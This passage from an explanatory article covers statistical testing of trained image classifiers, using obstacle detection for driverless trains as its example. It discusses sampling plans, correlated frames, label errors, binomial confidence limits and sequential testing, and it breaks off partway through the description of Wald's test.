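# Bounding the Residual Error Probability of a Trained Image Classifier by Statistical Testing

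## What a test of a trained image classifier is meant to show

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Engineers often build one as a convolutional neural network, which learns from labelled pictures instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nobody can tell which pictures such a network will get wrong by inspecting it, so testers use statistics to limit the uncertainty about its error rate. A tester runs the finished network on labelled pictures that were not used in training, counts the errors, and uses the count to calculate an upper limit on how often the network will err in use.

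Driverless freight trains are one reason to want that limit. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) considers a slow freight train, travelling at most 120 km/h, with no driver or other staff aboard. Driverless trains have run for decades on secured track with platform doors, where designers could neglect unexpected obstacles. This train runs on the open European network, where a person, a fallen tree or a car on a level crossing may lie ahead. The signalling system already keeps other trains out of its way. A neural network classifies images from a forward-facing camera, and the control unit brakes the train if an image is classified as "obstacle". Machines would also have to take over the staff's other jobs, such as noticing that the train has run over something, which is the subject of *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway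 Environment* (Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues, 2026).

If the network reports an obstacle where there is none (a false positive), the train stops unnecessarily and loses time. Gleirscher and colleagues put the false negative, where the network misses a real obstacle, at the top of their hazard analysis. The assessor who has to approve the train therefore asks how often the network will miss an obstacle. The answer is the residual error probability, p, which is the probability that the finished network misclassifies an image drawn at random from its intended use or, in the safety case, that it misses an obstacle. "Residual" refers to the error that remains after training.

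### What the network computes

In the University of Bremen technical report *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues trained a network small enough to describe in full. Its inputs are handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection commonly used for practice, and each is a grid of 28 × 28 grey values between 0 and 1. The digits 0, 1 and 2 stand in for three types of obstacle, and 3 to 9 for a clear track.

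The first layer is a convolution. It slides a 3 × 3 grid of weights across the image, and at each position it multiplies each of the nine pixel values by the matching weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The result is a 28 × 28 grid with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative value with zero. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which shrinks the grid to 14 × 14, or 196 numbers. The next two layers are dense, meaning each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant. The first of these turns the 196 numbers into 128 and applies ReLU again, and the second turns the 128 into four, one for each label.

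Softmax converts those four numbers into positive values that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, so 2, 0, 1 and 4 become 0.11, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.83. The label is the class with the largest value, here "no obstacle".

Training sets the 25,742 weights and constants of this small network, which then stay fixed, so the same image always gets the same label. p is a probability only because the next image from the camera is random.

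Nothing in the softmax calculation guarantees that a label with a value of 0.83 has an 83% chance of being right, although the values also look like probabilities. Peleska and colleagues found a test image with an "obstacle" in it that their network labelled "no obstacle" with a high softmax value. Because the label with the largest output is chosen, the train also drives on if the three obstacle types get 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and "no obstacle" gets 0.4, even though the obstacle outputs add up to 0.6. To find out how often a network errs, testers have to count its errors.

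### An error rate, a probability and a limit

Suppose a tester draws 100 obstacle images at random from those the train will meet, and the network misses two. The error rate on this test set is 2%, which describes only those 100 images.

The true error probability p depends on the network and its whole intended use, and nobody knows it. It need not be 2%. If it were, a fresh draw of 100 images would contain no misses about 13% of the time and five or more about 5% of the time. If p were 5%, about one in eight such draws would still contain two misses or fewer.

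The tester calculates an upper confidence limit (UCL) on the true error probability p from the test result, to allow for chance. For two errors in 100 images and a confidence level of 95%, the usual binomial rule gives a limit of 6.2%. If p were 6.2%, only 5% of such tests would produce two errors or fewer. With 200 errors in 10,000 images, the observed error rate is still 2%, but the limit falls to about 2.2%.

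Published results mostly give the error rate, or its complement, the accuracy. Herrmann and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 99.6% for their neural network, against 85% and 88.6% for two simpler methods. This is a good reason to prefer the network, but to calculate an upper limit on its error probability, an assessor would also need to know how many independent events the accuracy was measured on.

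The measured error rate also depends on which images the tester counts. In the Bremen digit experiment, the network missed an "obstacle" in 6 of the 60,000 training images (0.01%, printed as 0.1% in the paper) and in 52 of the 10,000 test images (0.52%). The rate was about fifty times as high on images the network had not been trained on.

### What the confidence level means

The 95% means that the rule for calculating the limit gives a correct limit in at least 95% of test campaigns. If p is really 5% and many testers each draw their own 100 images, those who see no misses calculate a limit of 3.0% and those who see one miss calculate 4.7%, both of which are too low. Those who see two or more misses calculate a limit of at least 6.2%, which is correct. The limit is too low for 3.7% of testers, within the 5% that the rule allows. A tester with a limit of 3.0% cannot tell from that campaign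 alone whether the limit is too low.

The confidence level, 1−α, is the share of repeated test campaigns in which the limit holds, and α is the accepted risk that it does not. The confidence level is not the probability that p lies below 6.2% for this network after this test, because p is a fixed number that either lies below 6.2% or doesn't. Assigning a probability to that requires a Bayesian calculation, which updates a prior opinion about p with the test results and may give a different number.

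Peleska and colleagues blur the two meanings of α. They write that the true p lies between zero and the limit "with a high probability", and at α = 0.001 they suggest that one could add α to the error probability and still be safe. The sum makes sense for a Bayesian, because even if the network failed on every image whenever p exceeded the limit, the chance of an error on the next image would rise by no more than α. But if α is a share of campaigns, the sum adds a share of campaigns to a probability of error per image. This matters little in their case, because they work with error probabilities of several per cent, but it would matter to an assessor who took 99.9% confidence for near-certainty about one particular train.

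α covers only the risk that random sampling produces a misleading test set. If the tester collected every image in sunshine and the train runs in fog, a confidence level of 99.9% does not account for the difference.

### Guarantees of other kinds

The error probability p is an average over all obstacle images, so an upper limit on it doesn't show whether the misses are concentrated on one type of obstacle. Suppose that one obstacle image in a hundred shows a person lying on the track. A network that misses all of these images and no others has a p of 1%, the same as a network that misses 1% of obstacle images scattered over all types.

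Formal verification can prove that a classifier gives the same label to every input in a small region, which no amount of sampling can do. The engineer picks an image and a permitted amount of change, and a solver either finds an altered version that gets a different label or proves that none exists. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) applies this kind of check to a classifier for aircraft on the ground. As the permitted change grows, the solver finds counterexamples in almost every case. A proof doesn't show how the network will handle new images, which may lie far from every image the engineer checked, and it doesn't give an error frequency that an assessor could use in a risk calculation.

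Learning theory also concerns frequencies, but its results usually apply to a training method or a whole family of networks. The main theorem of *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) holds, with a chosen probability over the draw of the training set, for every setting of the weights at once. Kohler, Krzyżak and Walter (2020), in *On the rate of convergence of image classifiers*, prove that the error of certain convolutional classifiers approaches the best attainable error at a rate that does not depend on the number of pixels, provided that the class probabilities are smooth and structured enough. *A novel statistical approach to analyze image classification* (2022) bounds the misclassification error of an idealised network that globally minimises the training objective, but does not address whether any actual training procedure would find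 it. These results help explain why training works, but the assessor has the narrower problem of testing one network whose weights are already fixed.

More general guarantees also give looser bounds. *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018) dismisses learning-theory bounds as "very conservative and thus of little use in practice" and tests the trained classifier instead. In *Margin Certificates for Voting Classifiers under Mixing Dependence* (2026), for example, nine convolutional networks vote on each image, and their vote is wrong 6% of the time. With 4,000 images, a certificate based on the margin of the vote guarantees only that the error is below 63%. An ordinary binomial limit from 4,000 independent images with 6% errors would be under 7%. The certificate's bound is roughly nine times as high, though the comparison is a little unfair because the certificate also allows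 for images that depend on one another.

### The Bremen report

The December 2023 report by Jan Peleska, Felix Brüning, Mario Gleirscher and Wen-ling Huang came out of HiDyVe, a research project led by Airbus. Peleska and his colleagues switched from aircraft to trains because they lacked the aviation data. Part I proposes a control system for driverless trains, argues that authorities could certify it, and estimates how often its obstacle detection would fail. Part II is mathematical. It divides the images that a network can receive into clusters and then into equivalence classes, which are roughly groups of images that the network treats alike. Part III compares two testing strategies.

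One strategy is black-box testing, which the authors call "model-agnostic". The tester needs labelled images and the network's answers, and nothing else. The other is grey-box testing, which also uses some knowledge of the network's internal structure. Here the tester calculates the equivalence classes from the layers and weights, and then requires the test images to hit every class. (In their conclusions the authors once call this "white box", but the tests still consist of showing the network images and checking its answers, so "grey" fits better.)

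Peleska and colleagues justify the extra work by saying that earlier attempts to determine the residual risk relied mostly on statistics alone and ignored the network's internals. They argue that without looking inside the network, a tester cannot show that the chosen images cover the relevant neurons and the connections between them. This is true of black-box testing, but it is less clear whether it is a defect, because the binomial limit requires images drawn independently and at random from the intended use, and its calculation does not involve the network's internals.

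The case against the black-box test has also changed. Gleirscher and colleagues rejected it because small error probabilities require very large samples, and Part II of the Bremen report still lists faster statistics as a benefit of knowing the clusters. But by the figures in Part III, the black-box test needs about 370,000 images and the grey-box test needs 450,000. Sample size is therefore no longer a reason to reject the black-box test, and the case against it has to rest on coverage.

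These figures come from a technical report, and nobody carried out the railway campaign it describes. At the time, the authors knew of no public collection of railway obstacle images, so they assumed a "fictitious" outcome of the search for classes, with a false-negative rate of 2%, and calculated how many images a campaign would need and what limit it would yield. They did run the class-finding algorithms, but on the handwritten digits. They left a trial with real and artificially varied track images to future work, and planned to begin with Open Sensor Data for Rail 2023, a then new German data set. More material for railway perception has appeared since, including a benchmark suite, *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026).

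## Choosing the error to measure and the images to measure it on

Before running a test, the tester has to decide which errors to count and what to divide the count by. If 500 of 1,000 images contain an obstacle and the network misses the obstacle in 20 of them, the misses are 2% of all images but 4% of the images with an obstacle. Either number could appear in a safety case as "the false-negative rate".

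The Bremen report uses two measures of error. For the black-box test, Peleska and colleagues draw only images with obstacles, so they estimate the miss rate given an obstacle. For the grey-box test, they draw images of every kind and divide the number of misses by the total number of images. In their worked example, 48% of images show a clear track that the network recognises, 48% show an obstacle that it detects, 2% are misses and 2% are false alarms. Half of the images contain an obstacle, so the network misses 4% of obstacles.

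Gleirscher and colleagues, whose hazard model the Bremen report adopts, need the miss rate among images that contain an obstacle. Their calculation starts when the camera faces an obstacle or delivers a degraded image (in dense fog, for instance), and they assume that this happens twice in 24 hours. Peleska and colleagues conclude from this model that a miss probability of up to 4% is tolerable. Their grey-box limit is 2.09% of all images, which becomes 4.18% of obstacle images. The hazard model has enough margin to allow the excess over 4%, but the conversion depends on an invented share of obstacle images, one half. If only one image in ten contained an obstacle, a network whose misses made up 2% of all images would miss one obstacle in five.

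In real operation, the share of images that show an obstacle is far smaller. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 864,000 a day. If the train meets two obstacles and each stays in view for 20 seconds, 400 of those images show an obstacle. A network that always output "no obstacle" would then be wrong on less than 0.05% of images.

### One obstacle, many images

A train's camera takes many images of an obstacle during a single approach. At 120 km/h, or 33 metres a second, it takes about 90 images as the train closes from 700 to 400 metres. Missing the obstacle in one image does little harm if the network detects it in the next and the train can still stop.

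How much the extra images help depends on how the errors cluster. If errors in successive images were independent, a network that misses 4% of obstacle images would miss the same obstacle three times in a row in 0.0064% of cases. But if it misses a grey boulder because of its colour, it will probably miss the boulder in all 90 images, and the miss rate per encounter stays near 4%. Gleirscher and colleagues in effect assume that the network gets one image per encounter. This is cautious, provided the test images show obstacles at distances where braking still helps.

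Rail vehicles have a braking distance about five times that of road vehicles, according to *OSDaR23* (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the German data set that the Bremen team planned to use. Tagiew and colleagues therefore ask for images of objects several hundred metres away. In the figures they collect on human drivers, the median distance for detecting an object of 0.4 square metres was over 750 metres at 30% contrast with the background, 240 metres at 8% contrast, and 60 metres at night with 30% contrast. A miss rate averaged over all distances and lighting conditions would hide differences of this size.

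*Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) adds 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to an obstacle, taken in controlled experiments. European rules allow a simplified approval for a vision system if its functions and interfaces are "similar" to those of the driver it replaces. The human data are per encounter, so an assessor who takes that route needs the network's results per encounter too.

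The hourly rate of missed obstacles is the probability of missing an obstacle multiplied by the number of obstacles per hour. With two obstacles in 24 hours and 4% of them missed, a single network without backup would miss one about every 300 hours. Both numbers are uncertain, and image tests reduce only the uncertainty in the miss probability.

The tester also has to define what counts as an obstacle. A person is an obstacle when on the track but not when on a platform. In OSDaR23 the most common labelled objects are people, such as passengers and staff, so a tester who counted every image of a person as containing an obstacle would partly be measuring how well the network finds people on platforms. The labels therefore have to record whether each object is in the train's path.

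Peleska and colleagues adopt a stricter definition of an error, using a rule from ANSI/UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. A correct answer counts as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason, for example if it recognises a hat only because there is a face underneath. But their formulas only compare the network's answer with the label, so a tester would have to find such cases by a separate analysis.

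### From operating conditions to a sampling plan

An operational design domain specifies the conditions in which the system has to work. For the freight train, these might be main lines in Europe at up to 120 km/h, by day and night, in rain and snow. p also depends on the operational distribution, which is how often each condition occurs. Suppose 30% of the obstacles a train meets appear at night, and the network misses 10% of those and 1% of the others. Then p is 3.7%. A test set with 5% night images would give an error rate of about 1.5%, and one with no night images would give 1%. Adding more images in the same proportions would not correct these estimates.

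A sampling plan turns the operational distribution into instructions for collecting images. For clear track this is fairly easy. The tester picks trips at random from the timetable, picks moments at random within those trips, and labels the images from those moments. The tester can also collect more images of rare conditions on purpose and correct for it with weights, but the weights again require the true frequencies. (If traffic or weather patterns change after the test, the plan is out of date, which is a separate problem.)

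Collecting obstacle images on random trips would take too long, since one train with two encounters a day would need about 500 years to meet the 370,000 obstacles that the black-box test requires. The tester therefore has to list the obstacle types, estimate how often each occurs, and produce the images in some other way. The Bremen example has ten types and at most two obstacles at a time, which gives 55 combinations. The invented figures spread the misses evenly over all 55. In a real plan, the frequencies would have to come from accident reports and track inspections, and for rare combinations they would be little more than guesses.

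The test images can be staged. For *RailGoerl24*, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) filmed amateur actors at a railway test centre in Görlitz, Germany. They varied the actors' age, clothing, posture and group size, and included a person lying on the track and one in a kangaroo costume. They made all the recordings on 24 April 2024, took no images at night, and for safety always drove the train away from the actors. The images are usefully varied and include cases that earlier public sets lacked, but the mix does not reflect how often such people appear on a railway line. A confidence limit computed from these images would therefore describe the network's performance only on the scenes staged that day.

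Another option is to insert obstacles into real images. In *OSDaR-AR*, Nesti, D'Amico and colleagues (2026) placed virtual boulders, animals and people in recordings from OSDaR23. They matched each object's brightness to the scene, blurred it slightly and used laser measurements to hold it in place as the train moved. Even with their refined method, reference points were off by 19 to 77 pixels on average, depending on the recording and the camera. A network might detect such an obstacle by traces of the insertion, which would make the measured miss rate too low. It might also miss an odd-looking virtual boulder when it would have detected a real one. Tagiew and his colleagues left the actors' faces unblurred in Görlitz for a similar reason, because a network trained on blurred faces can learn to detect the blurring.

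Fully simulated images can show any obstacle in any weather, but according to Nesti and colleagues they do not capture the full variability of real conditions. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) lists inaccurate labels and problems with synthetic data among the especially critical concerns for one component of a driverless regional train. Peleska and colleagues expect to rely heavily on altered images even once real obstacle data exist, because they need so many images. The resulting limit on the error probability would apply to images altered by the same program. To extend it to the railway, the tester would have to stage some of the same scenes for real and compare the miss rates on the real and altered images.

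### Public railway images

At least two public datasets had images of railway obstacles in 2023, although the Bremen team believed there were none. RAWPED had offered images of pedestrians since 2020, and OSDaR23 contained people, animals and staged fires. Most other public datasets were for finding rails or reading signals. The choice has grown since then, but mostly in small steps.

| Data set | Year | Images | Separate recordings | Content |
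|---|---|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 | 2019 | 8,500 | 530 videos | Rail and tram scenes from 38 countries |
| RAWPED | 2020 | 26,000 | 135 scenes | Pedestrians |
| OSDaR23 | 2023 | 1,534 | 45 | Hamburg; some staged dangers |
| RailGoerl24 | 2025 | 12,205 | 61 | Actors at one test centre |
| OSDaR26 | 2026 | 15,646 | More than 45 | Similar to OSDaR23, with longer recordings |
| OSDaR-AR | 2026 | 1,800 | 18 | Virtual obstacles in OSDaR23 scenes |
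| RAIL-BENCH, objects and rails | 2026 | 2,500 | Several sources | Hand-picked real scenes |

(For OSDaR23 and OSDaR26, one "image" is the set of pictures and measurements that all the sensors take at one moment.)

The largest recent collection, described in *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026), contains 88 minutes of labelled recordings in 263 sequences. It is not freely downloadable, but the German infrastructure company DB InfraGO provides it on request. *Release of the Open-Data-Set* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prototype-scale" dataset that combines real scenes from the German and French railways with simulated obstacles.

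None of these sets is a random sample of railway operation. Tagiew and his colleagues chose no specific operational design domain for OSDaR23, and the RAIL-BENCH team picked its frames by hand to make them as varied as possible. These choices are sensible for training or comparing networks, but an error rate measured on such a set does not estimate p for any particular train.

### Near-identical frames

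The table lists separate recordings because the number of images alone can greatly overstate the evidence. Two frames a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture, so a network that misses the obstacle in one will usually miss it in the other, and the second frame adds almost no evidence. FRSign, a set of French signals, has 105,352 images, but *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* rates its effective size much smaller for this reason.

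A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much smaller. Suppose the n test images come in groups of m, such as the frames of one recording. Write 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and let ρ be the correlation between the results for two images in the same group. Images in different groups are independent. If a single result has variance σ², the total for one group has variance mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ), because each of the m results is correlated with the m − 1 others. Grouping therefore multiplies the variance of the measured error rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The test is as informative as one with this many independent images:

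n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 100,000 frames in groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the effective sample size is 100,000 / 50.5, or about 1,980 independent images. If the network errs on 2% of the frames, the usual 95% upper limit on its error probability is 2.6% with 1,980 independent images, compared with 2.1% with 100,000.

Taking more frames from the same recordings barely increases the effective sample size. With the 1,000 recordings in this example and a correlation of 0.5, it can never exceed 2,000, however many frames each recording provides. Adding recordings does help, but matching 370,000 independent images at the same correlation and number of frames per recording would take almost 19 million frames from about 187,000 recordings.

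RailGoerl24 has about 200 frames per recording, even though its makers kept only every fifteenth frame of the video. At a correlation of 0.5, its 12,205 frames would be equivalent to about 120 independent images, and at 0.1 to about 580. Nobody has published the actual correlation, which depends on the network as well as the images. A tester can estimate it by checking whether the errors are concentrated in a few recordings. The formula also overstates the number of independent images here, because all 61 recordings share a site, a day and a camera.

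Peleska and colleagues call the independence of the images "the crucial problem" of black-box testing. They argue that a network may group images in ways that a person would not, so obstacles that look different to a person are not necessarily independent samples. This confuses independence with coverage, because if each image comes from a fresh random trip, the draws are independent however the network groups them.

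Gleirscher and colleagues assume a large database of obstacle images and a mechanism that selects images from it independently. But independent draws from a database give a limit on the error rate for that database only. A tester could get a very tight limit by drawing 370,000 times from the 12,205 images of RailGoerl24, but running the classifier once on each image would give the exact error rate for those images.

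The grey-box test has a similar problem, because its limit depends on how much the error rate varies between five batches of 90,000 images. If the tester scatters the frames of each recording over all five batches, the batches will resemble one another and the limit will be too low. Keeping each recording within one batch avoids this.

The test set can also contain near copies of training images. The split that Tagiew and his colleagues suggest for OSDaR23 puts one part of a recording sequence from Bergedorf station in the training set and another in the test set, and does the same for Altona station. The Bremen digit network did far better on its training images than on new ones, so testing on scenes that resemble the training images could greatly underestimate the error probability. RAIL-BENCH splits its images by location to prevent this.

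### Wrong labels

The tester counts an error whenever the network disagrees with the label, so a wrong label can create an error or hide one. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong, based on people checking labels that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models, but an assessor setting a confidence limit needs the error rate itself, not the ranking.

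Suppose a network misses 2% of obstacles and gives false alarms on 2% of clear images, and that 3.3% of the images labelled "obstacle" really show a clear track. The network correctly answers "no obstacle" for nearly all of these mislabelled images, but the tester counts those answers as misses. The measured miss rate is then 5.2%, so the network appears to fail even though its true rate is well within the 4% that Peleska and colleagues tolerate. They want a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, but the label errors shift the result by 3.2 percentage points. About 12,000 of 370,000 images would have wrong labels.

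Here the mistake is on the safe side, but label errors can also make a network look better than it is. Suppose a network misses the obstacle in 200 of 10,000 images that contain one. If the people labelling the images overlook the obstacle in 100 of those 200, those 100 images count as clear track and drop out of the calculation. The measured miss rate is then 100 in 9,900, or about 1%, when the true rate is 2%. It is plausible that people and networks would miss the same obstacles, because a small, dark, distant figure is hard for both to detect.

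How the images were labelled affects this risk. For RailGoerl24, an algorithm drew the first boxes around people and reviewers then corrected them, which saved up to 60% of the manual work. If the reviewers overlooked people the algorithm had missed, a similar network could miss the same people and the test would not count these misses as errors. The team behind the DB InfraGO dataset first labelled objects in laser measurements, then transferred the labels to the camera images. That should catch some objects that are hard to see in a photograph. DB InfraGO reviewed about 5% of the data at the end, but Diotallevi and colleagues do not say how many errors this review found.

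Other datasets have clearly incomplete labels. The RAIL-BENCH team judged the RAWPED labels systematically incomplete in all 135 scenes and left the set out of its comparison. It also found that, apart from the rails, only a few objects per image are labelled in RailSem19. The benchmark's own labels needed work too. In November 2026, KIT, the Karlsruhe institute that runs RAIL-BENCH, published a second release of the rail data with refined annotations.

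To deal with label errors, the tester has to recheck every image that counts as a miss and a random sample of the images labelled as clear track. With 370,000 obstacle images and a miss rate of 2%, there are about 7,400 misses to recheck, which is manageable. Rechecking only the misses would remove the label errors that make the network look worse and leave those that make it look better. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand of the clear-track labels is wrong, a reviewer would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no mistakes. Even one wrong label in a thousand may be too many if clear images far outnumber obstacle images, because the overlooked obstacles could then be a large share of all the obstacles in the set.

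## Calculating an upper confidence limit from the number of errors

Once the tester has n independent images from the intended use, with reliable labels, the rest is arithmetic. The network gets k of the n images wrong, and the upper confidence limit follows from n, k and the accepted risk α. (If the images come in groups, such as frames from one recording, n has to be the effective sample size.)

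### No errors

A network with error probability p classifies one image correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent images correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a run without errors becomes. The limit is the value of p at which the probability of such a run has fallen to α:

(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 100 images and α = 0.05 this gives 3.0%. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), so the limit is close to (−ln α)/n. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, the 95% limit after n error-free images is about 3/n, which is easy to calculate mentally. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99.9% confidence the limit is about 6.9/n.

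A tester who has a target for p can solve the same equation for n, giving n = ln α / ln(1 − p). Showing that p is at most 0.001 takes 2,995 error-free images at 95% confidence and 6,905 at 99.9%, so cutting α by a factor of fifty multiplies the sample by only 2.3. Lowering the target has a larger effect. Showing that p is at most 0.0001 at 95% confidence takes 29,956 images, ten times as many as for 0.001. For the 4% miss rate that the Bremen team considers tolerable, 74 error-free obstacle images would be enough at 95% confidence, and 170 at 99.9%.

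Under a plan like this, a network fails the test if it makes a single error. A network with a true p of 0.0005, half the target of 0.001, has only a 22% chance of classifying 2,995 images without an error. Even a network with p at a tenth of the target fails about one time in four. A sensible plan therefore allows for some errors.

### Some errors

The number of errors in n independent images follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly i errors is C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. After k errors, the limit is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability α:

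Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = α, summed over i from 0 to k

When k = 0, this is the equation for a run without errors. For larger k, a computer solves it by trying values of p. With 20 errors in 1,000 images, the upper limit at 95% confidence is p = 2.89%, because 20 or fewer errors would then occur 5% of the time. They would occur about 18% of the time if p were 2.5%, and about 3% of the time if p were 3%. The limit is also the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 = 21 and n − k = 980, which a spreadsheet can calculate.

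The limit is named after Clopper and Pearson, whose paper *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934) provided charts for it because there were no computers to do the search. Statisticians call it "exact" because, at every sample size, it is at or above the true error probability with probability at least 1 − α. To see why, suppose the true error probability is p₀. The limit falls below p₀ only when the error count is so low that, at p₀, a count that low or lower has probability less than α. Such counts therefore occur in less than a fraction α of test campaigns.

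Because the number of errors is always a whole number, the limit usually holds more often than its confidence level requires. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require exact intervals because they guarantee at least the stated confidence level, and describes the intervals' extra length as a drawback.

Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which splits α between the two ends. For 20 errors in 1,000 images, the upper end is 3.07%, which is a one-sided limit at 97.5% confidence. Reporting it as the one-sided 95% limit is safe because it is higher than necessary, but two teams that use different conventions will get different limits from the same data.

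### Simpler formulas

Many textbooks teach a limit based on the normal distribution. It starts from the observed error rate, p̂ = k/n, and adds a number of standard errors:

p̂ + z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here z is 1.645 for a one-sided confidence level of 95% and 3.090 for 99.9%. Wilson's limit, from 1927, uses the same approximation, but its standard error depends on the candidate value of p instead of the observed rate p̂. The limit is the larger solution of p − p̂ = z √(p(1 − p)/n).

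Hoeffding's inequality involves no approximation. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the observed average is below the true average by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to α and solving for t gives the upper limit p̂ + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

| Limit on p | 20 errors in 1,000, 95% | 20 errors in 1,000, 99.9% | No errors in 1,000, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 2.89% | 3.77% | 0.30% |
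| Normal | 2.73% | 3.37% | 0% |
| Wilson | 2.87% | 3.89% | 0.27% |
| Hoeffding | 5.87% | 7.88% | 3.87% |

The normal approximation seems adequate for a 95% upper limit but not for a 99.9% one. At 99.9% it gives a limit of 3.37%, but if p were that high, 20 or fewer errors would still occur about 0.7% of the time, which is seven times the accepted risk of 0.1%. The binomial distribution is skewed when p is small, so the symmetrical normal curve fits it poorly, especially in the tails.

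If a tester finds no errors, the upper limit from the normal approximation is zero, however few images the tester used. Suppose the true error probability p is 0.1% and many testers each draw 1,000 images. About 37% of them will see no errors and wrongly conclude that the network never fails, so the nominal 95% limit is at least p in only about 63% of tests.

Testing more images does not reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the two-sided normal interval contains the true value. At p = 0.5% and a nominal 95%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 images but only 79.2% with 592. The coverage drops because about 15% of test campaigns have exactly one error, and the extra image moves the upper end of their interval from just above 0.5% to just below it. Brown and his colleagues also reject the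 usual textbook precautions, such as requiring at least five or ten expected errors. Checking that condition requires knowing p, which the tester is trying to find, and the coverage can be poor even when the condition holds.

For small samples, "Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" recommends Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, and for larger samples a variant of the normal interval that adds a few imaginary successes and failures. It does not recommend the exact interval. However, its recommendations are for two-sided intervals with coverage close to 95%, where slightly low coverage is about as bad as slightly high coverage. In a safety case, low coverage is worse. Wilson's upper limit after 1,000 error-free images is 0.27%, but a network with p just above that would make no errors on 1,000 images 6.7% of the time. The exact limit is only 0.03 percentage points higher and keeps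 this risk at 5%, so there is little reason to use anything else.

Hoeffding's limit also holds in at least 95% of campaigns, but here it is about twice as high as the exact limit because it must hold for any error rate, including 50%, where the variance is greatest and about 13 times as large as at 2%. It is better suited to results that are not simply right or wrong, such as the fraction of an obstacle's outline that the network finds.

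All four limits use only the total number of errors. The grey-box test in the Bremen report instead calculates a Student t limit from the variation between batches, and stratified estimates use separate counts for different kinds of image.

### How many images to test

If the tester wants the limit to lie no more than a margin m above the observed rate, the normal formula gives a planning figure:

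n = z² p(1 − p) / m²

With p near 0.02, a margin of 0.001 and α = 0.001, the formula gives 9.55 × 0.0196 / 0.000001, or about 187,000 images. The exact limit requires slightly more, about 195,000. At p = 0.04 the formula gives about 367,000, close to the 370,000 images in the Bremen report's black-box test. Hoeffding's inequality, which can be used without estimating p, would require almost 3.5 million. Halving the margin quadruples each of these figures.

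The tester has to guess p before the test. If the guess is wrong, the limit is still valid, but its margin differs from the planned one. For example, if the tester plans for a p of 2% and it is actually 4%, 187,000 images give a margin of 0.14 percentage points instead of 0.1.

An assessor who only needs to know whether p is at most 4% can use far fewer images than a margin of 0.1 points requires. With 1,000 images, the tester can conclude at 99.9% confidence that p is at most 4% if the network makes no more than 21 errors. A network with a true p of 2% stays within that limit about two times in three. With 1,500 images, the limit is 37 errors, and the same network passes about nine times in ten. Those 1,500 images are less than 1% of the Bremen sample. The rest of the sample makes the estimate of p more precise, which is useful if p feeds into a larger risk calculation but isn't needed to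 show that the network meets the 4% requirement.

A network whose true p is close to the requirement needs many more images than this, because similar rates are harder to tell apart. At a true p of 3.9%, the margin could be at most 0.1 percentage points, and the test would again need hundreds of thousands of images.

### Deciding when to stop

All these calculations assume that the tester fixes n in advance. In practice, a tester may want to check the result as the images come in, because a very bad network is apparent early and it seems wasteful to label another thousand images for a very good one.

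Suppose the true p is just above 4%, and the tester wants a 95% limit of at most 4%. The tester checks after 74 images, and stops and passes the network if there are no errors. Otherwise the test continues to 117 images, where one error is acceptable, and then to 156, where two are. Each check is a correct 95% test by itself, but the network has three chances to pass, and the probability that it passes one of them is 9.2%, not 5%. More checks raise this probability further. It also rises above 5% if a tester extends a test that has narrowly failed and reports the final count as though that sample size had been planned.

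Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets testers check the results after every image while still controlling the risk of a wrong conclusion. *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* applies it to small neural networks that predict whether a machine, such as a cruise controller, could reach an unsafe state from its present one. The networks were required to have a false-negative rate of at most 0.2%, where a false negative is a state that the network classifies as safe even though the machine could reach an unsafe state from it.

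The test works like this:

1. The tester picks an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one on either side of the requirement, here 0.1% and 0.3%, and an accepted risk of 1% for each kind of wrong decision.
2. The tester keeps a running ratio, which starts at 1. It compares the probability of the results so far at the unacceptable rate with their probability at the acceptable rate.
3. Each false negative multiplies the ratio by 0.003/0.001 = 3. Every other result multiplies it by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998.
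4. If the ratio falls to 1/99, the network passes. If it climbs to 99, the network fails. In between, the tester draws another sample.

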